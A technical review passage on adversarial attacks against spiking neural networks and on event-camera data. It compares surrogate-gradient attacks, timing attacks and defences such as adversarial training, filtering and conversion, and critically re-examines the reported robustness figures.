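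If almost all the information is in the firing rates, an attacker can treat each neuron as a function from average input to average rate. The true function is a staircase, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The rate gradient approximation (RGA) replaces the staircase with two straight lines. The leaky neuron in the earlier example has a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.9. For this neuron, the lines have a slope of 0.2 for inputs up to 0.1, where the neuron never fires, and about 0.52 for inputs from 0.1 to 2. With RGA, the attacker also no longer has to store the membrane potential at every time step.

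Bu and colleagues compared RGA with an ordinary surrogate attack at ε = 8/255. Under FGSM, RGA raised the success rate on a spiking ResNet-17 from 84.2% to 92.9%. The gain was larger, from 67.1% to 80.1%, when they transferred the images to a separate network in a black-box test. RGA had little room to improve on the ordinary attack under five-step PGD, because both fooled undefended networks on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images with direct encoding.

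They also compared spiking VGG-11 networks with a conventional one whose activations were rounded to a few levels. Under the ordinary surrogate attack, the spiking networks looked slightly more or slightly less robust than the conventional one, depending on the leak. Under RGA, they were less robust at every leak setting. The test used only FGSM, but the advantage that Sharmin and colleagues had attributed to the leak disappeared.

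RGA worked less well on rate-coded input, where iterative PGD fooled the network on 57.1% of images and one-step FGSM on 58.0%. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is another of the warning signs. The random encoding is probably the cause, since each PGD step follows a gradient computed for a different spike train. Running the attack over twice as many time steps as the network normally uses averages out some of this randomness, and it raised FGSM's success rate to 60.5%.

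The approximation can also fail almost completely. When Lun and colleagues attacked a spiking transformer on ImageNet using PGD at 8/255, the attack succeeded on 2.8% of images with RGA and 99.9% with the surrogate gradient used in training. Testing with RGA alone would therefore have made the network look almost perfectly robust.

HART, an attack by Hao and colleagues (2024), restores timing information by combining a gradient based on firing rates with one that follows the dependence between time steps. Lun and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. PGD at 8/255 fooled this network on 28.2% of images with the training surrogate, 46.5% with RGA and 59.6% with HART. The methods can therefore differ widely on defended networks, where the accuracy figures matter most, even though they perform almost equally on undefended ones.

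### When the training surrogate is unknown

A trained spiking network doesn't contain the surrogate gradient used to train it, so even a white-box attacker may not know which one was used. Someone who extracts the network from a chip learns its connections, thresholds and leak, but not how the backward pass was computed in training. Lun and colleagues call this the problem of invisible surrogate gradients.

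Their solution derives the surrogate from the network's own behaviour. It is a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ of the membrane potentials, measured while the network runs:

g(u) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − θ − b)² / (2σ²))

Here u is the potential, θ the threshold and b a shift of half a standard deviation. Most neurons fire less than half the time, so most potentials lie below the threshold. Without the shift, these neurons would dominate the gradient. For the neuron that is 0.6 below its threshold, the formula gives 0.22 if the potentials are spread out (σ = 1) and 0.06 if they are clustered (σ = 0.3). In the second case, the neuron is an outlier that the attack is unlikely to flip.

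To test this potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), Lun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six surrogates and attacked each version with all six, using FGSM at 8/255. The rectangle with a half-width of 0.5, which gave zero in the first example, succeeded on only 21% to 29% of images, even on the network trained with it. The arctangent succeeded on 59% to 69% and PDSG on 80% to 85%.

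PDSG's lead is much smaller when the attack takes more steps. Under PGD at the same budget, attacks using the training surrogate fooled the standard ResNet-18 on 99.8% of images, and attacks using PDSG fooled it on 100%. HART did better than PDSG on a VGG-11 at 2/255, with success rates of 48.1% and 39.2% respectively.

One result in the study also casts doubt on all the white-box figures for the adversarially trained network. At a budget of 2/255, PGD with PDSG succeeded on only 10.7% of images and Auto-PGD with PDSG on 21.6%, while Square Attack, which uses only the output scores, succeeded on 44.8%. Lun and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained against PGD at exactly this budget. But Square Attack found its adversarial examples within the same budget, so the white-box attacks had missed them. Part of the network's measured robustness therefore seems to come from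 adversarial training making gradient attacks less effective without removing the adversarial examples.

For binary inputs, Lun and colleagues combine PDSG with a search for the fewest possible changes.

1. Compute the gradient and pick the ten entries where flipping a 0 or 1 should help most.
2. Flip each of these separately and measure how the loss really changes. A gradient describes tiny changes, so it is unreliable for a jump from 0 to 1.
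3. Keep the flips that help. Repeat with ten more candidates each round until the network misclassifies the input.
4. Rank the flips by their measured effect, and use a binary search to find how many of the weakest can be undone without restoring the correct class.

This attack fooled the network on 82 of 100 CIFAR10-DVS recordings while flipping at most 800 of the 327,680 entries in each (0.24%). With no limit on flips, it succeeded on all 100, with a median of 303 flips, about a seventh of what spike-compatible gradients needed. Other attacks on event streams also alter the timing of events.

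### Networks trained without backpropagation

Some spiking networks never had a usable training gradient. Local learning rules avoid sending exact errors backwards through the network, partly because the brain is unlikely to do so and partly because this makes training on a chip easier. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, studied three such rules:

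- Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer, but through fixed random matrices in place of the network's weights.
- Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, again through random matrices.
- Local error learning gives each layer its own loss, computed from a random readout of that layer.

Networks trained in these ways looked more robust than backpropagation-trained ones when Lin and Sengupta computed the attack with the same training rules, because those rules estimate the true gradient poorly. With random feedback, if a neuron's real weight is 0.5 and the feedback value is −0.3, the attacker gets the wrong sign for that connection and changes the input in the direction that helps the network. With local error learning, the gradient that reaches the pixels reflects the first layer's own loss and contains little information about the final class.

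The attacker can instead build a network with the same layout as the target, copy the trained weights into it, compute an ordinary surrogate gradient by backpropagation, and then run FGSM or PGD as usual. Lin and Sengupta found this hybrid attack much stronger than attacks using locally computed gradients on all their datasets. It also worked on conventional networks trained with local rules.

The attack is presented as a use of transfer between models, but the copy has the same weights and neurons as the target and so computes the same output. This makes it closer to a normal white-box attack with a corrected backward pass, like BPDA. The threat model never required the attacker to use the training rule. The apparent robustness came from a poor choice of attack, and a local training rule gives no protection against an attacker who has the weights.

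### Trying several surrogates and keeping the worst case

The safest simple procedure is to try several surrogates, since nobody can tell in advance which will work. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) used such an ensemble attack, and Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues adopted it in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025). The evaluator runs the full attack separately with surrogates of different shapes and widths until one succeeds. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attempt fails, which is also how AutoAttack combines its four attacks.

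Schmolli and colleagues apply the ensemble to FGSM, ten-step PGD and two versions of Auto-PGD. They warn that the usual practice of reusing the training surrogate can make a network seem more secure than it is. The ensemble can also be stronger than RGA, an attack designed for spiking networks. On one adversarially trained network in the 2023 study, PGD left 19.65% accuracy with the ensemble and 26.51% with RGA.

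Xu and colleagues' mixed dynamic spiking estimation attack combines several surrogate gradients. It was about three times as effective as Auto-PGD against groups of adversarially trained spiking networks, and it can target conventional networks at the same time.

The ensemble of five surrogates takes five times as much computation as a single surrogate. Each surrogate also applies the same shape to every neuron, although some neurons are close to their thresholds and others are far from them.

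### How far the figures fell in late 2025

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, give every neuron its own surrogate. They begin with a measure of how much gradient a surrogate g loses at distance x from the threshold:

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −|x| to |x|

The total area under g is 1, so G is the share of that area closer to the threshold than the neuron is. At a distance of 0.6, G is 0.69 for the arctangent and 1 for the rectangle with half-width 0.5, which means the rectangle's gradient has vanished completely.

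A sharper surrogate is closer to the true spike function, but G rises towards 1 sooner. Wang and colleagues therefore make each surrogate as sharp as they can while keeping the neuron's expected G below a chosen limit, usually between 0.82 and 0.90. During the attack, they keep a running average of each neuron's distance from its threshold, separately for every image and time step, and set the sharpness in inverse proportion to this average. With a limit of 0.87, the basic formula gives the arctangent a sharpness of about 5.1 at an average distance of 0.6 and about 31 at 0.1, compared with 2 in the first example.

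They also changed the PGD step. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel value by a full step, even if its estimated gradient changes sign at each iteration. Their version averages the gradient over iterations, divides it by its typical size and caps the result at the step size, so a value whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves.

They ran the attacks for 100 iterations at ε = 8/255, mostly on adversarially trained networks. They don't define the success rates they report, but each must be the share of all images that the network misclassifies under attack, so subtracting it from 100% gives robust accuracy. The rates can't be newly fooled images as a share of all images, because on CIFAR-100 they are higher than the clean accuracy. The denominator can't be just the correctly classified images either, because every rate on CIFAR10-DVS, which usually has 1,000 test images, is a whole multiple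 of 0.1%.

The first five columns of results under attack use Auto-PGD, and the last uses the new step rule.

| Data and training | Clean | RGA | PDSG | Training surrogate | HART | Adaptive surrogate | Adaptive surrogate, new steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 78.7% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with weight regularisation | 80.0% | 39.0% | 32.6% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
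| CIFAR-10, with a penalty on dense gradients | 77.9% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 34.2% | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 77.4% | – | 30.5% | 21.5% | 55.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 51.9% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard adversarial training | 79.7% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 63.9% | 64.6% | 53.0% | 50.9% |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack fell from 24.6% with the training surrogate to 11.6%. It fell from 21.5% to 1.4% for the network with parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. Almost all of that network's apparent robustness was therefore false. HART, which Hao and colleagues derived for a different neuron model, left it with 55.3% accuracy.

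A single well-tuned surrogate for the whole network achieves about two-thirds of the improvement that comes from adapting the surrogate to each neuron. With the new step rule, the training surrogate left the standard CIFAR-10 network at 24.9% accuracy. An arctangent with one well-chosen sharpness for the whole network reduced this to 16.0%, and the adaptive version reduced it to 11.6%. Tuning that one number adds little work to any evaluation.

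RGA and PDSG did worse here than the plain training surrogate, although their developers had reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparisons favored attacks that make fast early progress, because they used ten or fewer PGD steps. That can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Lun and colleagues also found PDSG far ahead of the training surrogate under Auto-PGD on their adversarially trained network. Each team uses a different training surrogate, so a comparison with it partly measures how suitable that team's surrogate happened to be for attack.

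The new attack isn't always the strongest. On a network with rate-coded input, where Wang and colleagues averaged each gradient over ten random spike trains, HART lowered accuracy to 36.4% and the adaptive surrogate only to 37.2%. The attacks' success rates on the CIFAR-10 networks were also still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations, so even the lowest accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high.

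## Attacks on event-camera data and spike timing, 2021 to 2026

The attacks in the previous section mostly changed pixel values in still images. With an event camera's recording, an attacker can instead add, delete or move events. Moving an event in time has no equivalent in a photograph. Deleting or moving events generally requires access to the data between the camera and the network, but a flickering light in the camera's view might be enough to add events.

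### Budgets for events

The grid of time bins that a network receives can be binary, recording only whether a pixel had an event in each bin, or integer, recording how many it had. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 permits no valid change to either, and a budget of 1 is far too loose because it lets an attacker change every entry, or 327,680 entries with ten time bins, two polarities and 128×128 pixels. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* still uses ℓ∞ for integer grids, but counts changed entries (the ℓ0 norm) for binary ones.

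Counting changed entries works well for added and deleted events, but a moved event changes two entries, and the count doesn't show how far it moved. Timing attacks therefore use up to three limits: the largest shift of any event, the sum of all shifts, and the number of events moved. If an attacker moves two events by one bin and a third by four bins, the three values are 4, 6 and 3.

### A gradient attack and a noise filter

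In *R-SNN*, Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021) attacked a four-layer spiking network on DvsGesture, a set of event-camera recordings of 11 hand gestures. Their attack adds a perturbation to selected frames of events and updates it by gradient descent on −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The attack cut accuracy to 15.15% on DvsGesture and from 95% to 4% on N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera.

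As a defence, they used a background-activity filter, originally developed to remove sensor noise. A moving object triggers neighbouring pixels at about the same time, while noise tends to produce isolated events. For each event, the filter writes the time stamp into the memory cells of the surrounding pixels, up to a set distance s. It then checks the event's own cell, which holds the time of the latest nearby event, and removes the event if more than a set time t has passed since then. The paper's text states this comparison backwards, but its pseudo-code is correct. With t = 10, the filter keeps an event if a neighbour fired 4 time units earlier, but removes it if the last one fired 25 units earlier.

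With the filter, accuracy on DvsGesture under attack was about 90% for a wide range of settings and peaked at 91.67%. It dropped to 48% at t = 500, the longest time setting, presumably because the filter then let most of the perturbation through. A very short time setting also removes real events, so accuracy at t = 1 was 62.5% to 83%, depending on s.

Marchisio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and includes it in the attack. The peak was again 91.67%, and they concluded that a gradient-based attack can't learn what the filter does. This is a weak reason to trust the filter, because the filter either keeps or removes each event and so has no useful gradient, and the attack apparently used no smooth substitute such as BPDA. The attack also did most of its damage in the first iteration and hardly improved afterwards, so it may be a poor optimiser.

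### Attacks that get past the filters

*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, showed that much simpler attacks get past this filter. Three of them need no gradient and only switch pixels on for the whole recording. The Frame attack uses the border of the image, the Corner attack uses a growing group of pixels in one corner, and the Dash attack uses two adjacent pixels, which it moves until the network makes a mistake. The background-activity filter is largely ineffective against these attacks because each of the pixels has a neighbour that has just fired.

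A second filter, the mask filter, counts the events at each pixel and removes them all if there are more than T. This catches pixels that are always on. The team then designed a version of the Dash attack that moves to the next pair of pixels after a set number of frames, th, so no pixel has enough events to be filtered out when T is above th.

| Attack on DvsGesture (92.04% clean) | No filter | Best result with background-activity filter | Mask filter |
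|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 15.15% | Over 90% | High for T of 50 or more |
| Frame | 9.85% | Little better than no filter | High for large T |
| Corner | 0% | 15.15% | High for large T |
| Dash | 0% | 28.41% | High for large T |
| Moving Dash, th = 50 | 7.95% | 59.09% | Below 23.5% if T > 50, 71.21% at T = 25 |

An attacker who knows about the mask filter can therefore evade it unless the defender sets T below th. But a low T reduces accuracy even without an attack, by more than 20 points at T = 25. The 71.21% in the last row is about the same as the filter's accuracy on clean recordings, so the filter causes nearly all of the loss at that setting.

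### Fewer changes, and a test on a chip

In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) tried to fool a network by changing as few events as possible. They adapted SparseFool, which uses DeepFool to find the nearest class boundary and then looks for a sparse perturbation that reaches it. Near a boundary, DeepFool's steps become so small that they no longer change any spike count, and the search stalls. Their version, SpikeFool, sets a minimum step size and rounds every entry to a whole number. It fooled the network on over 99% of N-MNIST samples, compared with only 12.9% without the minimum step.

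| Attack | N-MNIST success | Median changes | DvsGesture success | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeFool | 99.88% | 272 | 99.87% | 200 |
| Spike-compatible gradients | 100% | 865 | 99.77% | 1,346 |
| Marchisio and colleagues' gradient attack | 74.41% | 32,300 | 92.44% | 227,343 |

Büchel and colleagues attribute the large numbers in the last row to the attack's lack of rounding and limits. Lee and Myung (2021) make a more basic objection in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, arguing that the attack doesn't threaten a real camera system because nobody can convert such altered frames back into events.

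SpikeFool often inserted small patches of events in key areas instead of scattering them. Adversarial training raised the median number of changes it needed on DvsGesture from 438 to 1,434, but the attack still succeeded on 97.65% of samples.

Büchel and colleagues also ran the attack on Speck2b, a neuromorphic chip. They computed the altered recordings in simulation, in 100 time bins, and sent the events to the chip at the corresponding times. On 777 DvsGesture samples, the attack succeeded 88.05% of the time on the chip and 93.28% in simulation. Successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 events, or 9.3%. The chip stores weights with only eight bits, processes events in continuous time and drops some when too many arrive at once, but these properties gave little protection, even against an attack computed only in simulation.

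Büchel and colleagues also tested patches of events designed to push the prediction for any recording towards a chosen gesture, as a light source in view of the camera might. Averaged over the 11 target classes, the patches succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip, compared with about 20% for random patches. But the success rate of the "arm roll" patch fell from 63.6% in simulation to 5% on the chip, which couldn't process all its events. They inserted the patches into the data and didn't build a physical light source.

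*Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that learns a probability of flipping each input entry, then flips the entries whose probability exceeds 0.5. In *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, Ren, Yang and Wu (2026) spread perturbations to events nearby in space and time, and report a 100% success rate on several event-recognition networks.

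### Moving events in time

In 2021, Lee and Myung attacked the timing of events fed to ResNet-34, a conventional network. The network's input had ten time bins per polarity and used the events' time stamps as values, so they could run PGD on the time stamps directly. Shifting events by at most a twentieth of the recording's length fooled the network on 95.11% of samples from N-Caltech101, a set of event recordings of objects.

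*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a timing attack on spiking networks with stricter limits. The attacker knows the network's weights but may only move existing events to other time bins. Each event keeps its pixel and polarity, and no two events with the same pixel and polarity may share a bin. Because the number of events at each pixel does not change, a monitor that counts them over the whole recording would not detect the attack.

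The attack has to choose among a huge number of discrete moves, so it works with probabilities:

1. Give every possible move of every event a score, and turn each event's scores into probabilities with softmax.
2. Rank all the moves by probability and carry them out in that order, skipping any that would land in an occupied bin or exceed the budget.
3. Run the network on the resulting recording and compute the loss.
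4. For the backward pass, replace the real grid with the expected one, x̃[t] = Σₛ π[s→t] x[s], where π[s→t] is the probability of a move from bin s to bin t.
5. Adjust every score by one step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat 20 or 40 times.

If an event in bin 4 has a 0.6 probability of moving to bin 5 and a 0.4 probability of moving to bin 3, the expected grid contains 0.6 of an event in bin 5 and 0.4 in bin 3. In the real grid, the event moves to bin 5, or to bin 3 if bin 5 is occupied. The forward pass uses the real grid, and only the gradient is approximate, as in BPDA. When Yu and colleagues used the expected grid in the forward pass instead, the attack's success rate on one network fell from 98.5% to 84.3%. The loss also includes penalties for overcrowded bins and for exceeding the budget.

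They divided each recording into ten bins and attacked only recordings that the network had classified correctly. The table gives success rates on binary grids.

| Data | Spiking network | Every event may move one bin | 1,000 events moved | 2,000 events moved | 4,000 events moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DvsGesture | ResNet-18 | 98.9% | 27.7% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| DvsGesture | VGG | 96.4% | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
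| DvsGesture | Transformer | 92.1% | 43.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | ResNet-18 | 100% | 26.0% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | VGG | 100% | 25.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Transformer | 100% | 52.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

On N-MNIST, moving 400 events (14.2% of the total) fooled each of the three networks tested on at least 98.5% of samples. Forcing a particular wrong class is much harder. On DvsGesture, moving 4,000 events (2.45% of the total) made the VGG network output the chosen class in 62.8% of cases.

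The attack is less successful on integer grids. With 4,000 moves, its success rate against the VGG network for DvsGesture was 67.4%, compared with 98.9% on the binary grid. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on binary grids relies heavily on whether a bin contains an event, while counts change more smoothly. With the same 4,000 moves, increasing the number of time bins from 10 to 40 cut the success rate on the binary grid from 98.9% to 13.3%, partly because a finer grid has more occupied entries to disturb.

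Yu and colleagues argue that such small shifts are realistic because event cameras have timing errors. That is doubtful with only ten bins. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so each bin covers 30 milliseconds if the bins are equal, while event cameras resolve time to the microsecond. An event near the edge of a bin needs only a tiny shift to move into the next bin, but an average one has to move about 15 milliseconds.

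They also compared their retiming attack with SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack, which can add and delete events. On the VGG network for DvsGesture, with a budget of 4,000, retiming succeeded on 98.9% of samples, compared with 85.0% for the sparse dynamic attack and 25.5% for SpikeFool. But the budget counts a moved event once, although the move changes two entries, while for the other attacks it counts every changed entry. When retiming and the sparse dynamic attack can each change 4,000 entries (2,000 moves or 4,000 flips), their success rates are similar on VGG (87.2% and 85.0%), but retiming does much worse on ResNet-18 (67.9% and 91.2%).

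### Retiming against defended networks

Yu and colleagues used their own attack to adversarially train the VGG network for DvsGesture. The table gives accuracy under attack, and the rows without a defence are calculated from the published success rates.

| Grid and training | Clean | Each event up to 1 bin | Each event up to 3 bins | 8,000 bins in total | 4,000 events moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
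| Binary, no defence | 95.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Binary, limit on total shift | 48.3% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Integer, no defence | 94.8% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Integer, limit on total shift | 68.8% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Integer, limit on events moved | 72.2% | 41.0% | 37.5% | 51.4% | 51.4% |

On binary grids, adversarial training halved clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. On integer grids it did improve robustness, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. In the fourth row, accuracy under attack rises from 40.6% to 43.4% when the limit on moving events increases from one bin to three. Every one-bin attack is also allowed under the three-bin limit, so the search must have missed some adversarial examples, and the true accuracies under attack are probably lower than those reported.

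Filtering didn't stop the attack either. Yu and colleagues tested a filter that suppresses rapid repeated events at a pixel, and smoothing over time and space. With light smoothing over time, the retiming attack with 4,000 moves still succeeded on 97.1% of samples, while the success rate of the sparse dynamic attack fell from 100% to 35.5%. Full spatial smoothing reduced the retiming attack's success rate to 3.0%, but left clean accuracy at only 22.9%. Yu and colleagues describe applying the smoothing to a tenth of the recordings, which can't be quite right because that couldn't lower clean accuracy from 95.1% to 71.5%. They didn't test the background-activity filter, which might catch events that have moved away from their neighbours in time.

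### Which networks are exposed to timing attacks

Yu and colleagues ran the timing attack on three spiking and three conventional networks at once, all using the same binary N-MNIST grids. With shifts of 500 bins in total, it fooled the conventional networks on 92.6% to 97.1% of samples and the spiking ones on only 28.2% to 50.9%. These results don't support the paper's presentation of timing as a weakness of spiking networks in particular.

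With all three limits applied at once, the ranking reversed for two of the three architectures. For ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of samples for the spiking version and 71.6% for the conventional one. But the same attack had reached only 70.6% on the spiking version when the total shift was the only limit and was set to the same value. Adding limits can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the earlier search did not find much stronger attacks that were available. Both kinds of network are clearly vulnerable, but neither ranking is reliable.

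Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, identify more precisely which networks are exposed, using an attack that divides each coarse time window into several fine bins and moves events only between bins of the same window. If a network receives only the sum over each window, its input doesn't change. One such network, with 93.81% clean accuracy on DvsGesture, gave exactly the same output before and after the attack.

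The change does reach networks that receive the fine bins. When the attacker moved up to 10% of the events in DvsGesture recordings, the attack succeeded most often on a GRU, a non-spiking network that processes its input step by step (98.67%), followed by a convolutional spiking network (81.56%), a non-spiking transformer (50.96%) and a spiking residual network (34.06%).

Attackers can therefore alter timing as well as what they could alter in a still image, but this applies to any network that receives timing information, including spiking networks. Summing events over longer windows removes part of this vulnerability. In Lee and Myung's experiments, altered events made for a network with ten time bins fooled a network with a single bin on only 0.72% of samples. Longer windows don't stop attacks that move events from one window into the next, as Yu and colleagues' attack does. Summing over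 the whole recording would stop those too, but it would discard the order of events, which some tasks need, such as reliably telling a clockwise arm movement from a counterclockwise one.

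## Training and certifying spiking networks against attack, 2021 to 2026

Event filters are meant to clean the input before it reaches a spiking network. Other defences change the network itself, and most of them build on adversarial training. Adversarial training takes more computation for spiking networks than for conventional ones, because the gradients for both the attack and the weight update have to run back through all the time steps. Researchers therefore often train against a weak attack, with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and only one or two attack steps, and then test at 8/255.

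### A penalty on the weights

*SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) combines adversarial training with a penalty that limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most a layer can enlarge a change in its input. Ten layers that can each double a change can make it 1,024 times larger, but only about 2.6 times larger if each layer can enlarge it by at most 10%. The penalty limits how much a flipped spike affects later layers, though it can't stop a tiny change from flipping a spike in a neuron close to its threshold.

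This method improves accuracy under attack only slightly. Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to retrain WideResNet-16, a residual network with wide layers, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255 was 14.2%, compared with 12.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

### Conversion from a robust conventional network

Another approach is to do most of the adversarial training in a conventional network, where it takes less computation, and then convert that network into a spiking one. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* introduced the method in 2023, and Schmolli and colleagues extended it to networks with most of their connections removed.

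1. Train a conventional network on adversarial examples.
2. Give every connection an importance score, learn the scores while the network is under attack, and remove the connections with the lowest scores.
3. Copy the remaining weights into a spiking network of the same shape.
4. Feed training images through it and set each layer's threshold from the largest inputs its neurons receive, scaled down so that enough neurons fire.
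5. Fine-tune the weights and thresholds on one-step adversarial examples, without restoring any removed connections.

On CIFAR-10, a converted VGG-16 with all its connections had an accuracy of 92.0% on clean images and 27.9% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Removing 90% of the connections lowered these figures to 89.5% and 26.1%. A spiking network with the same connections, adversarially trained from scratch, had an accuracy of 9.7% under the attack and took 40.6 hours to train on one GPU, compared with 24.5 hours for the whole conversion process.

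All these attacks used an ensemble of surrogates, which made them much stronger. Under FGSM, the network with 90% of its connections removed scored 54.8% when the attacker used only the training surrogate, 50.4% with the best single surrogate and 41.1% with the ensemble.

The first step, training the conventional network, matters most. When Schmolli and colleagues trained it with a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255 and gave robustness more weight in the loss, the converted network's accuracy under attack rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%.

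However, conversion doesn't always preserve robustness. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, a conventional VGG-11 kept 23.5% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Its spiking version had about the same clean accuracy but kept only 8.9% under the ensemble attack.

### Fewer non-zero gradient entries

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2024) adds a training penalty that makes the input gradient sparse, so that the network's output responds to fewer of the input values. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example shows why this could help. In that example, an attack shifts the output √n times as much as noise does, where n is the number of non-zero weights. If only 49 of the 784 weights are non-zero, the ratio falls from 28 to 7. Liu and colleagues derive a similar relation for spiking networks.

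*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty together with adversarial training on a VGG-11. The network kept 28.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, compared with 23.0% for SNN-RAT, but its clean accuracy was lower (88.3% versus 91.4%).

### Potentials further from the threshold

Jiang and colleagues' own method controls the distribution of membrane potentials. Their training surrogate is a triangle that passes gradient only for potentials within a distance γ of the threshold. If the potentials follow a normal distribution with mean μ (measured from the threshold) and standard deviation σ, the share inside this range is

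Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ = 1, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, Ω is 48%. If the mean moves to −1.5 and the standard deviation grows to 1.5, Ω falls to 32%. The method adds the average of Ω over all layers, channels and time steps to the training loss. This is much cheaper than penalising the input gradient directly, which would require backpropagating through a backpropagation. In practice, the mean fell during training and the spread grew, as in this example.

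With adversarial training, the VGG-11 reached 90.7% clean accuracy and 33.4% under seven-step PGD.

Wang and colleagues' method, threshold guarding, is similar but works on single neurons. It penalises every potential V that lies within a margin δ of the threshold θ:

max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, because a strong penalty at the start prevents the network from learning. It reduced the number of neurons close to their thresholds by about 40%. The task depends on some of the remaining ones, so Wang and colleagues also add random noise to the potentials. Without noise, a neuron just below its threshold always fires if an attack pushes it across. With their noise variance of 0.4, a push of 0.1 changes its probability of firing by only about six percentage points.

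However, small changes in probability add up over many neurons. The noise also gives the attacker a true derivative, because a neuron's expected output changes smoothly with its potential even though its actual output jumps.

### Codes based on spike timing

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, changed the encoding instead of the training. In their synchronised rate code, a brighter pixel still sends more spikes, but each pixel's spikes are packed into the last steps of the time window. In a ten-step window, a pixel with intensity 0.3 fires at steps 8, 9 and 10. A small converted network using this code kept 96.4% accuracy on MNIST under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

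The attacker computed these perturbations on the original conventional network, which has no spike timing, so the test shows little about an attacker who takes spike timing into account. The budget was also small compared with the average of 1.40 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to fool a convolutional network on MNIST in Michels and colleagues' tests. Ding and colleagues also found that attacks computed on spiking networks were weaker than those computed on conventional ones. They counted this in favour of spiking networks, but it could equally mean that the attacks' gradients were poor.

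### Results and how they were tested

The table includes an undefended network, SEW-ResNet-18, which is central to the debate about sparse gradients. All budgets are ℓ∞ except the last.

| Defence | Data and network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack | Several surrogates or adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (SNN-RAT) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16 | 8/255 | 91.4% | 14.2% | PGD, 40 steps | Not here, but in later work |
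| Conversion | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 8/255 | 92.0% | 27.9% | PGD, 10 steps | Yes, ensemble |
| Conversion, 90% of connections removed | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 8/255 | 89.5% | 26.1% | PGD, 10 steps | Yes, ensemble |
| Sparse gradients with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 8/255 | 88.3% | 28.6% | PGD, 7 steps | Not here, but in other tests |
| MPD-SGR with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 8/255 | 90.7% | 33.4% | PGD, 7 steps | Two gradient methods, run separately |
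| Threshold guarding with SNN-RAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 33.1% | PGD, 40 steps | Averaged over noise, on CIFAR-100 only |
| None | CIFAR-10, SEW-ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 73.8% | 34.3% | PGD, 7 steps | No |
| Synchronised rate code | MNIST, three-layer network | 0.5 (ℓ2) | – | 96.4% | PGD computed on a conventional network | No |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the attacks differ too much in strength. The network with threshold guarding scored 54.6% under seven-step PGD and 33.1% under 40 steps. The seven-step results in the table would probably also fall under a longer attack.

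### Does a smaller gradient make a network more stable?

Several of these methods reduce the gradient on purpose, so they may produce gradient obfuscation instead of stability.

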